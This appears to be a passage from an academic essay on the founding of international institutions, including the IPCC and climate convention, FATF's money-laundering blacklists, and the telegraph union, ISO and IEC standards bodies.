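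The American government was also worried about Tolba, who had offended some of its Latin American allies during the ozone talks. Both it and WMO reportedly wanted to stop him from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy. But WMO knew little about policy responses, so UNEP had to be involved. Joint sponsorship gave the panel UNEP's expertise without putting Tolba in charge.

International officials still influenced the design, which is broadly consistent with Johnson's work on the staff of existing organisations. The United States never formally sent its detailed proposal to WMO, partly because its representative there resisted the idea. WMO took over, and in March 1988 invited governments to join a slightly modified version of the proposed panel. N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to WMO, had worked on a broad assessment of climate in the early 1970s. He argued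 that the new panel should cover the effects of climate change as well as its causes, and helped to draft the 1987 resolution. At the panel's first session, in November 1988, Tolba suggested three working groups, on science, impacts and responses, and most delegations agreed. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States took the three chairs, as agreed beforehand.

But Tolba's campaign led the United States to ask for a body whose members were governments, so it did not protect the new body from them. The staff had more success in shaping what the panel studied than in making it independent.

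### Information, expertise and control

On a functional reading, governments needed to agree on what the problem was before they could bargain over who should do what. Some evidence suggests that people at the time saw this need. In the mid-1980s the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked Bolin whether another assessment was worth the trouble. Bolin replied, as Schneider recalled in 1991, that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. The EPA and the State Department also wanted governments involved so that they could resolve scientific disputes before negotiating.

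The panel gains trust by involving governments. Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. Abbott and Snidal would instead expect states that need trustworthy information to seek it from an independent body. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a report on a proposed scientific panel for drug-resistant infections, recommends the climate panel's approach, arguing that those who must act on an assessment should help to make it. Because governments approve the summaries, many people regard them as political bargains. Extensive review partly offsets this. For one of the three volumes of the climate panel's second assessment, published in the mid-1990s, 700 experts from 58 countries commented on the drafts.

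Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the climate convention, thought taking part in the panel had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. His testimony supports the claim that the panel was useful, but it is weaker evidence of why governments founded it, because he was describing an effect he saw afterwards.

Other scholars credit the scientists. Hughes, in a review of this literature, quotes Matthew Paterson's view that the panel is the expert community on climate "at its most organised". The sequence of events partly supports him, because the Villach findings prompted Tolba's letter, which prompted the American debate. Expert panels in 1974 and 1975, when the evidence was much thinner, had led to no such debate. But the scientists had asked for work towards a convention, and governments responded by taking over the assessment. According to a study summarised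 by Allan (2014), the panel's purpose was to "reassert governmental control" over the science. Peter Haas, who developed the theory of expert communities, doubts that the panel is a good example of one. Expertise explains why governments took notice in 1986 better than it explains the kind of body they created.

Pielke's claim that Washington helped to create the panel to resist climate activism is therefore about half right. It fits the motives of the White House and perhaps the Department of Energy, but the compromise also needed the support of agencies that wanted a convention. Much of the evidence on their motives comes from a 1995 account by Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak. Hecht had helped draft an early plan for the panel, so he knew the discussions well but had reason to present his side favourably.

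### A convention that asked for reports

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, which took the bargaining away from the panel. The committee produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in May 1992. It aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* puts it. Members must publish inventories of their emissions and describe what they are doing about them. Richer members must also adopt policies aimed at returning emissions to 1990 levels, but that target is not binding. The convention created a secretariat and a regular conference of its members but did not establish penalties.

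European governments had wanted a firm commitment to hold emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, but President George H. W. Bush's administration refused. Reporting was the commitment that every important government could still get approved at home. The United States then joined quickly, and was the first industrialised country to do so, according to SEEC, a coalition of Democrats in Congress.

Reports can do much less in these conditions than inspectors did in the earlier model. The convention contained no firm promise for a government to break. Even if there had been one, a country that responded to a neighbour's excess emissions by raising its own would have added to the warming it wanted to prevent. Information was useful for planning and public criticism, but governments were still tempted to leave emissions cuts to others.

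A functional theorist can reply that the climate convention was meant as a beginning. The Vienna Convention of 1985 had also contained little beyond research and information exchange, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Creating the forum first also saves on transaction costs, because states do not have to settle membership and procedure again in later talks. The climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. The permanent forum had made the next negotiation easier to hold without reducing the cost of cutting emissions.

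### Why ozone was different

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Members later agreed to phase them out. Governments went much further on ozone than on climate, and better science does not explain the difference. Agrawala thinks that when governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone in 1985, the evidence on climate was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone.

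Sprinz and Vaahtoranta proposed in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) that a country's position depends on how much harm it expects from a problem and how much reducing its own emissions would cost. These two factors give four types of country.

| | Cheap to cut emissions | Expensive to cut emissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Badly exposed to the harm** | Pusher, which demands strict rules | Intermediate |
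| **Little exposed to the harm** | Bystander | Dragger, which resists strict rules |

A country can change type if technology makes cuts cheaper. The matrix also explains how one government can lead on one problem and resist on another. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led on ozone but opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone and keen on climate. A government's general attitude to international organisations cannot explain both reversals. But exposure and cost are hard to measure. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's measures classed the United States as an intermediate on ozone, although it behaved like a pusher.

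Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because the two agreements' expected costs and benefits to the country differed so sharply. In 1988 the EPA estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had made the cuts alone. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated benefits to the United States of about $12 billion and costs of about $325 billion.

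Such figures depend heavily on the value placed on a life and on harms far in the future. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support Sunstein's argument, and thinks that other motives may have guided governments. He also points out that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. But the estimated benefit for ozone was about 170 times the cost, so only an enormous error would reverse that result. The President's Council of Economic Advisers had already concluded during the negotiations that controls were worth their cost.

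Domestic politics also made CFCs easier to regulate than greenhouse gases. American CFC producers expected restrictions at home, and in 1986 they supported international limits, which would bind their foreign competitors too. American banks had asked for much the same thing before the Basel accord. There were only a few large CFC producers, and they could hope to sell substitutes. Action on climate threatened coal and oil companies, which had no comparable substitute business in sight.

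The United States thus had reason to protect the ozone layer even if it acted alone, like the rich household that will pay for a street lamp by itself. Other countries could still free-ride, but Scott Barrett, whose experiments on thresholds appear earlier, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions changed their incentive to join.

Suppose there are 11 countries. A country that stays outside the treaty saves 3 but loses 0.5 in trade for each member. If four others are members, it loses 2, so it does better to stay out. If eight others are members, it loses 4, so it does better to join. The turning point is six other members. With fewer, members are tempted to leave, and with more, outsiders want to join. To guard against getting stuck below such a point, the drafters delayed the protocol's start until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption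 between them, had ratified it.

The threat also has to be believable. Members could stop buying CFCs from outsiders with little harm to themselves, and their own producers would gain. Greenhouse gases come from making and moving almost everything, so a similar ban on imports from countries outside a climate treaty would hurt the countries that imposed it, and the outsiders might retaliate. Governments have less reason to write a penalty into a treaty if using it would harm them, and outsiders then have less reason to fear it.

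In both cases the world as a whole stood to gain from cooperation, but each government's gains from its own cuts differed greatly between the two. The temptation to cheat was greater on climate than on ozone, yet enforcement was weaker, which counts against the prediction that states create stronger enforcement where the temptation is greater. Governments accepted penalties for ozone when the most important of them would have wanted to comply anyway. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they fit the earlier warning that states may fail to agree on enforcement where they most need it.

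### After the American withdrawal

The United States is now leaving the climate bodies it did much to create. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists both the convention and the panel, though their legal positions differ.

A country must give a year's notice to leave the convention. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) records that the United States did so on 27 February 2026, so it remains a member until 27 February 2027. Its exit from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which countries set their own climate targets, had already taken effect on 27 January 2026, according to an earlier UN notice.

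The panel has no treaty, so the United States had no membership to cancel in the same way, and in practice it had already left. The memorandum does not list WMO or UNEP, the panel's parent organisations, and a future administration could presumably return by sending a delegation.

Rejoining the convention may be harder. The Senate approved it in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count or a president would need a new two-thirds vote. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental campaign group, considers the withdrawal itself unlawful. Whatever the courts decide, the convention did little to lock the United States in, because undoing a commitment that had bound seven presidencies took only a letter and a year's wait.

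The convention's meetings have continued. The United States sent no delegation to the 2025 conference in Brazil, as E&E News' *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty* reports, and the next conference took place in Türkiye in November 2026. In June, China, the European Union and Canada jointly hosted a ministerial meeting in Brussels, where China's environment minister said that the process would not stop or slow down because some countries stayed away, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Hegemonic stability theory would predict more trouble than this, but less than a year has passed, and a body that demands little of its members is easy to keep going. In October, however, a UN report said that the world was losing ground on climate change and named the United States as a big reason (KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*).

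The IPCC is in worse condition. At Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish its next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* from that month. One group of countries wants all three in time for a 2028 review of global progress, while others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want some of them later. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, the case for delay is that the faster schedule would leave authors less than three years and make the science follow a political calendar.

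The quarrel spread to the budget because some governments thought certain spending plans favoured a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have used even the money it already had. At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They put off the timetable until March (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of December 2026). A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said the panel could continue only "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief reported.

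The timetable dispute began in 2024, before the United States withdrew, and the governments blocking agreement are ones that stayed, though the loss of American money cannot have helped. Those governments can block agreement because the panel decides by consensus among its members. In 1987 parts of the American government valued an intergovernmental panel as a way to delay action on climate change. By leaving, the United States has given up its say over the panel's reports, which other governments can still delay.

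## The founding record of the financial-crime body

In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed in Paris to set up a task force against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. Their declaration, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, also supported the work of the new climate panel. The task force began with 15 rich countries, while the panel was open to all governments.

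### A task force against drug money

The leaders dealt with laundering under the heading of drugs. They asked the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to assess what governments were already doing to keep criminal money out of banks and to consider further measures. France was to call the first meeting, and the task force's report was due by April 1990. The declaration contains no plan for a permanent organisation.

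American drug policy explains much of the interest in laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 had already enlisted American banks to help combat financial crime. The war on drugs drew attention to traffickers' profits, and in 1986 the Money Laundering Control Act made laundering a crime in itself. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said American officials then realised that American banks would be at a disadvantage against foreign ones, and the new law would not solve the problem, unless other countries also made laundering a crime.

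In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with other governments over records of large dollar transactions. It let the president cut off uncooperative countries' banks from American payment systems. The Basel accord on bank capital had also begun with demands from Congress.

The United States had willing partners. *Toronto Summit Calls for Enforcement Initiatives on Drugs and Terrorism* (Zagaris, 1988) reported that G7 leaders, meeting in Toronto in June 1988, had promised a ministerial task force on the drug trade, including its financing. Britain had also passed a law against laundering drug money in 1986. Its ministers thought Britain had done most of the work on the subject, and that pursuing the profits would achieve more than further action where the drugs were grown.

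The G7 invited eight other countries to take part. Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, lists them as Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The European Commission joined too. Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland were known for bank secrecy, so the founders included some countries that stood to lose business. None of the founders was a developing country or an island tax haven.

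The task force published forty recommendations in April 1990. It recommended that governments make laundering drug money a crime, and that banks identify their customers and keep records for at least five years. It also recommended that banks be allowed or required to report suspicious transactions without breaking secrecy laws. The recommendations were not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them. Members put them into national law and reviewed one another's progress.

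### Why not the United Nations

In the Paris declaration, the leaders left most other work on drugs to the United Nations, including helping farmers replace drug crops. They also relied on the UN for criminal law, calling for prompt ratification of a convention, signed in Vienna in December 1988, that required its members to make laundering drug money a crime. They used a club of states for banking rules.

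The declaration does not explain this division, but there are several likely reasons. Fifteen governments could produce a report in nine months. The work required people who understood banks, and Roger's theory predicts that financial officials will prefer an informal body. A UN body would also have given a vote to countries that earned money from secrecy.

Daniel Drezner considers the last reason the most important in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argues that the governments with the largest markets, chiefly the United States and the European Union, choose a forum according to who agrees with them. When they agree with each other, they can work through a universal organisation if few other states object. If many smaller states object, they write the rules in a club and then press all other states to adopt them. He regards the campaign against money laundering as a model case of the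 second pattern.

Later events suggest that a club could achieve more than a binding UN decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. According to Morse's figures, fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001, and only about 20 had a strong one in 2009. By about 2015, more than 100 did. In between, FATF began publishing its current lists of countries that fell short of its standards.

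In the early years, members rejected the idea of a blacklist and relied on reviews and peer pressure. But they had foreseen that some countries would not apply the recommendations, the problem the lists would later address. The 1990 recommendations asked banks to take special care with customers from those countries.

### The first blacklist

In June 2000 FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None of the 15 was a member at the time. Over two rounds FATF examined 47 countries and territories and listed 23 of them. It warned that members might respond with anything from closer checks on transactions to a complete ban, but it called for such countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. FATF removed the last country from the list in 2006.

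In 2000 members also threatened to suspend one of their own, Austria, because it allowed anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. But unlike the listed countries, Austria had helped write the rules it was breaking.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose members included many of the listed countries, disliked this unequal treatment. FATF wanted their help in assessing countries, and it added no countries to the list after 2001.

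### From evaluation to the bank counter

Most non-members belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow FATF's standards. The present system dates from 2010 and begins with an evaluation. About once a decade, a team of experts studies a country's laws, visits to see whether officials apply them, and grades the results. Governments discuss the draft before they publish it.

A country with too many failing grades automatically becomes a candidate for listing, and its government gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF usually puts the country on what outsiders call the grey list, for governments that have agreed to fix their faults by a deadline. The blacklist is for more serious cases. FATF asks governments to require extra checks on business with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures.

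Banks have reasons to react to grey-listing even though it does not oblige them to stop doing business with a country. Their regulators can fine them for failing to check customers properly, and Morse puts these fines at nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks must check risky customers more closely, but the rules leave it unclear which customers are risky, so a published list of countries gives them a simple guide.

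Suppose a foreign bank earns $2 million a year from handling payments for banks in a small country. After FATF lists the country, the extra checks cost $1.5 million a year, and the bank estimates a 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $1 million a year. It now expects to lose $0.5 million a year, so it leaves. If it earned $20 million a year from a larger country with the same costs and risk, it would stay. The penalty of being listed therefore depends on how much legitimate business a country offers as well as on how much crime passes through it.

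In the last step, businesses press their governments to comply. Morse found that banking associations in listed countries did this, even though banks seldom ask for stricter regulation. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also campaigned for reform. Some proposals for AI, discussed later, would similarly certify countries and restrict trade with those that fail.

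### Listing and new laws

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) tests whether the lists changed national policy by comparing when listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. The automatic threshold helps this comparison because it leaves governments less freedom to pick targets for political reasons.

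After 60 months, about 25 per cent of unlisted countries had adopted such a law, compared with nearly all listed ones. Morse also estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. The two estimates are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption. When 75 per cent of unlisted countries still have no such law, a rate eight times higher would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent, of listed countries without one.

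In 2009, about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed already had a strong law, while none of the countries it later listed did. Since FATF chose countries for their weak laws, the two groups differed from the start. But the listed countries overtook the others, which is hard to explain by their starting point alone. They even moved faster than Germany and Brazil, both FATF members.

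The countries for which cross-border banking mattered most adopted the laws fastest. This supports Morse's view that the pressure came through markets, though these countries may also have been more exposed to direct demands from the US government.

New laws may not reduce crime. Morse reports that terrorist attacks fell after countries adopted strong laws, but she does not claim that the laws caused the drop, since a worried government may take several measures at once. She knows of no good data on how much money is laundered.

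### Do banks really punish listed countries?

Researchers disagree about the financial harm. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, review earlier studies that often found little effect, including Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of tax havens. They attribute some of these weak results to the use of annual data, which can hide what happens around the date of a listing. Banks may also act during the evaluation, before the list appears. Their own study uses more frequent data and looks for a sudden change when FATF publishes its decision. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

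| Study | What it examined | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000 to 2007 | Little systematic change in their share of world financial business |
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payments between countries | 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments received, with no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Banks' cross-border liabilities, 2010 to 2015 | A fall of about 14 per cent |
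| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital flows and bank transactions | Inflows lower by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

Morse's estimate is the least secure of the three that found harm. Only ten of the 47 listed countries had complete data. When the sample includes all 47, plus 88 countries that FATF never listed, the estimated fall shrinks to less than 3 per cent and could be due to chance. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the damage is concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries that trade a lot, so an average over all listed countries may hide it. They also find that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

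However, the lists can change laws if governments merely expect harm from them. An official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect of being blacklisted concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the ...". If governments overestimate the danger, they may pass laws to avoid a penalty that would have been small.

### Small states with little to gain

In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), Sharman concluded that poorer countries adopted these rules because of coercion through the lists, imitation of other states and competition to look respectable to investors, not because they had seen evidence that the rules worked. In a study of Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu from the same year, he and Percy Mistry found that the costs of compliance had outweighed the benefits.

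The benefits are as hard to measure as laundering itself, so a small state may gain more than it can document. The central bank of the Bahamas, for example, runs an annual conference on financial crime, which Morse sees partly as an effort to improve the country's reputation. But a country with few banks and little financial crime has to pass much the same laws as a large financial centre. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might doubt it needs them. Banks have also withdrawn from some small countries. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to deal with Vanuatu or Nauru, although the lists were only one possible reason.

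The small states fit Gruber's account of the losing joiner quite well. Suppose a haven earns 5 from criminals' deposits, and the resulting crime costs the world 50, of which the haven bears 1. If it closes the business, it loses 4 and everyone else gains 49. The others could pay it 5 to stop, and everyone would be better off. Instead they threaten it with a listing that would cost it 6. The haven closes the business to avoid the larger loss and is 4 worse off than before the club existed.

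FATF offered havens technical help with new laws but did not compensate them for lost business. In one respect, most havens do worse than the states that join in Gruber's account, because they follow FATF's rules through a regional body without being members or having a vote on those rules. The governments' losses may still benefit their citizens if the money had been protecting corrupt officials or local gangs.

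### Whose problem was it?

The functional reading is that launderers can easily move to whichever country checks least, so members have reason to agree on a common standard and to care about outsiders. This fits the American concern about competition and the early advice on customers from lax countries. It does not explain why the founders left so many of those countries out of the talks, or why members later threatened them instead of offering to pay them.

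Simmons's 2001 theory of dominant financial centres explains this better, though money laundering was one of the cases she used to develop it. A haven loses business if it copies strict rules. If it refuses, it harms the dominant centre, because criminals can bring their money back into the centre through the haven's banks. Simmons expects pressure through an international body under these conditions.

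If power decides who must comply, the strongest financial centres should be able to neglect their own rules, and there is some evidence that they do. Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries. Morse also points to American trusts and property, where weak rules have let people hide money.

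FATF's pressure has extended beyond Washington's opponents and weak states. It has listed Greece, Turkey and the Philippines, all American allies, and it threatened to suspend Turkey, a member. Poor countries are nevertheless over-represented among listed countries. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that more than half of the countries then on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, though FATF had recently added Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco.

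In *Creating Demand for Global Governance* (2007), Rainer Hülsse argues that functionalists take for granted that states saw laundering as a global problem. In his view, FATF had to persuade them of this, and so helped to create the demand it was supposed to meet. Finnemore had made a similar claim about UNESCO and science policy.

FATF cannot have created the demand among its founders, because the American and British laws of 1986 and the UN convention of 1988 came before it. Hülsse's argument is stronger for countries that had never treated laundering as a separate crime. It may also help explain why FATF, which began as a task force on drug money, took on terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. For terrorist financing, though, the attacks on the United States did more to create the demand than any argument by FATF's staff.

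### The club in late 2026

FATF's 38 member jurisdictions now include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Its blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and closer checks on business with Myanmar.

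On the same day, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list. FATF announced that Algeria and Namibia had left it in June. In February, FATF (2026) had added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, reports that Vietnam remains on the list and that FATF members will consider further steps if the country does not make progress by their next meeting.

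Russia, which FATF blacklisted in 2000 and admitted in 2003, is one of its 38 member jurisdictions. Members suspended it in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The suspension barred Russia from meetings but still required it to apply the standards and pay its dues. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to also blacklist Russia, but FATF decides by consensus, and some member governments have kept close ties with Moscow. Members left Russia off the list again in October.

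## The founding record of the standards bodies

Apart from disputes over whose standard to adopt, technical standards should be the functional theory's easiest case, because they usually pose a coordination problem. A telegraph office gains nothing by sending signals that the office across the border cannot read, whereas a bank can profit by taking criminals' deposits while its competitors turn them away.

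### A telegram at the border

In 1852 a telegram from Paris to Baden, a German state across the Rhine, stopped at Strasbourg. A French clerk copied it onto a form and handed it across a table to a clerk from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which began as a telegraph union, describes this office in its history, *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*.

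Each country had its own telegraph equipment, and governments also had to agree on prices. Prussia's territory was scattered, so it needed 15 agreements with other German states just to connect Berlin to its own borders, according to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015). In 1849 Prussia and Austria linked Berlin and Vienna through a shared station at Oderberg. The line could carry messages in only one direction at a time, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates. Taking turns can settle a distributional conflict, and here both sides could tell from the date whose turn it was.

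Four German-speaking states formed a telegraph union in 1850, and France and several neighbours formed another in 1855. The German union decided in 1851 to connect its members' lines directly, and France, Belgium and Prussia agreed the next year to let lines cross their frontiers. Governments had therefore begun to eliminate border clerks well before 1865. But a telegram crossing Europe could still come under as many as three slightly different conventions.

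The French government invited other European powers to Paris to write a single treaty. *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965) reports that the French foreign minister, Drouyn de Lhuys, said at the opening session that the existing conventions no longer suited the advances in science, the longer lines and the growing number of connections. This is good evidence for the functional theory, because a founder described the need before the union existed. It also fits Keohane's expectation that governments want regimes where they have more business with one another. Twenty states signed the treaty on 17 May 1865. If every pair of them had made a separate agreement, they would have needed 190.

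France had some advantages in the negotiations. French officials wrote the first draft, a Frenchman chaired the drafting committee, and the franc became the currency for setting prices. But the delegates spent 16 meetings amending the draft. They agreed that each country should charge a single price across its territory, with exceptions for Russia and Prussia.

France did not invite Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs, and expected those companies to adopt the new rules anyway. The founders of an arms control agreement could not have left out a great power so readily, but an outsider that ignored the common telegraph rules would mainly have made its own customers harder to reach.

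At first the union consisted of a treaty, a set of service regulations and a plan for further conferences. The founders put the lasting principles in the treaty and the technical details in the regulations, so that they could update the details without negotiating a new treaty. Governments had common rules for three years before they decided, in 1868, that they also needed a permanent office and staff.

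### Federations of standards bodies

Governments owned most European telegraph lines, but private firms made most machinery and electrical equipment. The two main bodies that write standards for such products are the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947. Both are federations of national standards bodies, not organisations of states. In most rich countries the national member is non-governmental, though many poorer countries are represented by a government body or a mixed public-private one.

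Governments helped create one of ISO's predecessors. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) explains that ISO came from a merger between a federation founded in 1926 and a committee that the United States, Britain and Canada had set up in 1944. The three governments wanted common standards for the war effort and for reconstruction. The war helps explain when ISO was founded, but ISO took many of its rules from the older federation.

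Firms often have their own reasons to follow ISO's standards. Common dimensions for freight containers, for example, let a shipping company move a container from a ship to a train without unpacking it. ISO needs few staff because firms pay for most of the experts who write the standards. Its secretariat employed 163 people in the early 2000s. ISO had published more than 18,000 standards by January 2010, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010).

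But even an obvious need does not always produce a common standard. Household plugs still differ between countries, including countries that use the same voltage. Suppose a common plug would be worth 3 to each of two countries, and the one that switches must spend 4 on new sockets. Together they would gain 2, but the country that switched would lose 1, so each waits for the other. The country that keeps its plug could pay the other to switch. But if new sockets cost 7, the two countries together are better off using adapters. Büthe and Mattli think the actual cost would be enormous, because many countries would have to replace every socket.

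Until the 1980s most product standards were national, and few people outside engineering had heard of ISO. Then governments cut tariffs, and differences between national standards became a more obvious obstacle to trade. Some countries used standards to protect their own producers. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety body adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. It withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then the season was nearly over.

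The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, in force since 1995, requires members to base regulations that affect access to their markets on international standards wherever possible. Governments thus gave legal weight to ISO's standards 48 years after its founding, and to the IEC's after 89 years. This legal weight came too late to explain why engineers and national bodies founded the two federations.

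*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) helps to explain why governments now rely on standards bodies. Büthe and Mattli write that governments wanted the economic benefits of common rules and often lacked the expertise to write them. The trade agreement also gave firms more to lose, because if a manufacturer lost an argument in a technical committee, foreign regulators might now require its competitor's design.

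### Where strong states needed others

In a 1991 article, Krasner compares four kinds of communication and argues that relative power decides the terms of such agreements. The table gives his results, with the practical reason strong states did or did not need others.

| | Could strong states act alone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio and television broadcasting** | Yes, because a signal can cross a border without permission | No regime |
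| **Remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites)** | Yes, because a satellite needs no help from the country below | No regime |
| **Radio spectrum** | No, because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other | A regime, with little conflict before the 1970s and more afterwards |
| **Telecommunications** | No, because national networks have to connect | A regime, with little conflict before the 1980s and more afterwards |

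In the first two cases, Krasner writes, states disagreed about basic principles and the stronger ones did as they pleased. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted satellite owners to obtain a country's consent before releasing data about its territory. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the principles on remote sensing adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1986 did not mention consent. They entitled an observed country only to access the data at a reasonable cost, so the states with satellites gave up little by agreeing to them.

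Even a strong state suffers if a weaker neighbour's transmitters drown out its own signals, so all states needed rules for the spectrum. They quarrelled little as long as they mainly wanted to avoid interference. Satellites later made certain frequencies valuable, as well as positions in the orbit where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Countries could claim both first come, first served. Levin describes the complaint that this shifted extra costs onto developing countries, which arrived late. Opponents of reserving frequencies and positions in advance answered that a fixed plan would hold back new technology.

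Here the telecommunication union's design helped the weaker side. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) points out that every state had one vote, so the rich countries could not ignore the poor ones. The delegates of 1865 had used the same rule in their drafting committee because some states had sent two delegates and others one, and the Swiss delegate wanted to correct the imbalance.

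Hasenclever and colleagues also report a 1993 study by Kai-Uwe Schrogl that confirms most of Krasner's observations on satellites. The advanced countries had accepted egalitarian principles because they thought only the detailed rules would matter. Poorer countries then rallied around those principles to demand reform. But Schrogl found that they would have failed if their material position had not also improved.

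Krasner's comparison supports a limited version of the functional theory. States agreed on rules where even the strong ones needed them, but power largely decided whose preferences the rules reflected. It is harder to tell whether need or power explains why some regimes never formed, because Krasner's two conditions tend to occur together. Depending on others' cooperation gives a state less power over them.

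Peterson (2004), in *Diverging Orbits*, explains the two cases without a regime differently. She finds that negotiations over satellite television and remote sensing took place at about the same time but had different results. In her account, governments' aims depended on how they understood each problem, including which actions they thought acceptable and whose expertise they thought relevant. If she is right, Krasner groups together two cases that differ in a way the balance of power does not explain.

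### Why European firms did better

Büthe and Mattli found that European firms did better than American firms at getting their technical preferences adopted at ISO and the IEC. If national power decided the outcome, the two groups should have done about equally well, because the United States and Europe have similar economic resources. Thomas Loya and John Boli, who studied the two bodies in 1999, thought that engineers there looked for the best technical solution regardless of nationality, but that would also give neither side a lasting advantage.

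A survey in 2001 and 2002 covered standards experts at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain and Sweden. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 per cent.

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect international bodies to develop more of the standards | 87% | 95% |
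| Want standards developed first and foremost at the international level | 52% | 93% |
| Say first proposals differ often or very often from their current practice | 21% | 9% |
| Usually know about a new standard by the public enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to act for them | 3% | 16% |

Most firms on both sides expected the shift to international standards to continue, but American firms were much less happy about it. The first proposals were further from their existing products, so they had more to change.

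Early information matters because ISO and IEC committees settle the scope of a standard first and the details later. They do not reopen an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright, and they can overrule objections made without a technical reason. The public enquiry is the last stage at which a firm can affect the content. A firm that first hears of a proposal at that stage may be able to correct a measurement, but it is probably too late to argue that the standard should cover a different design.

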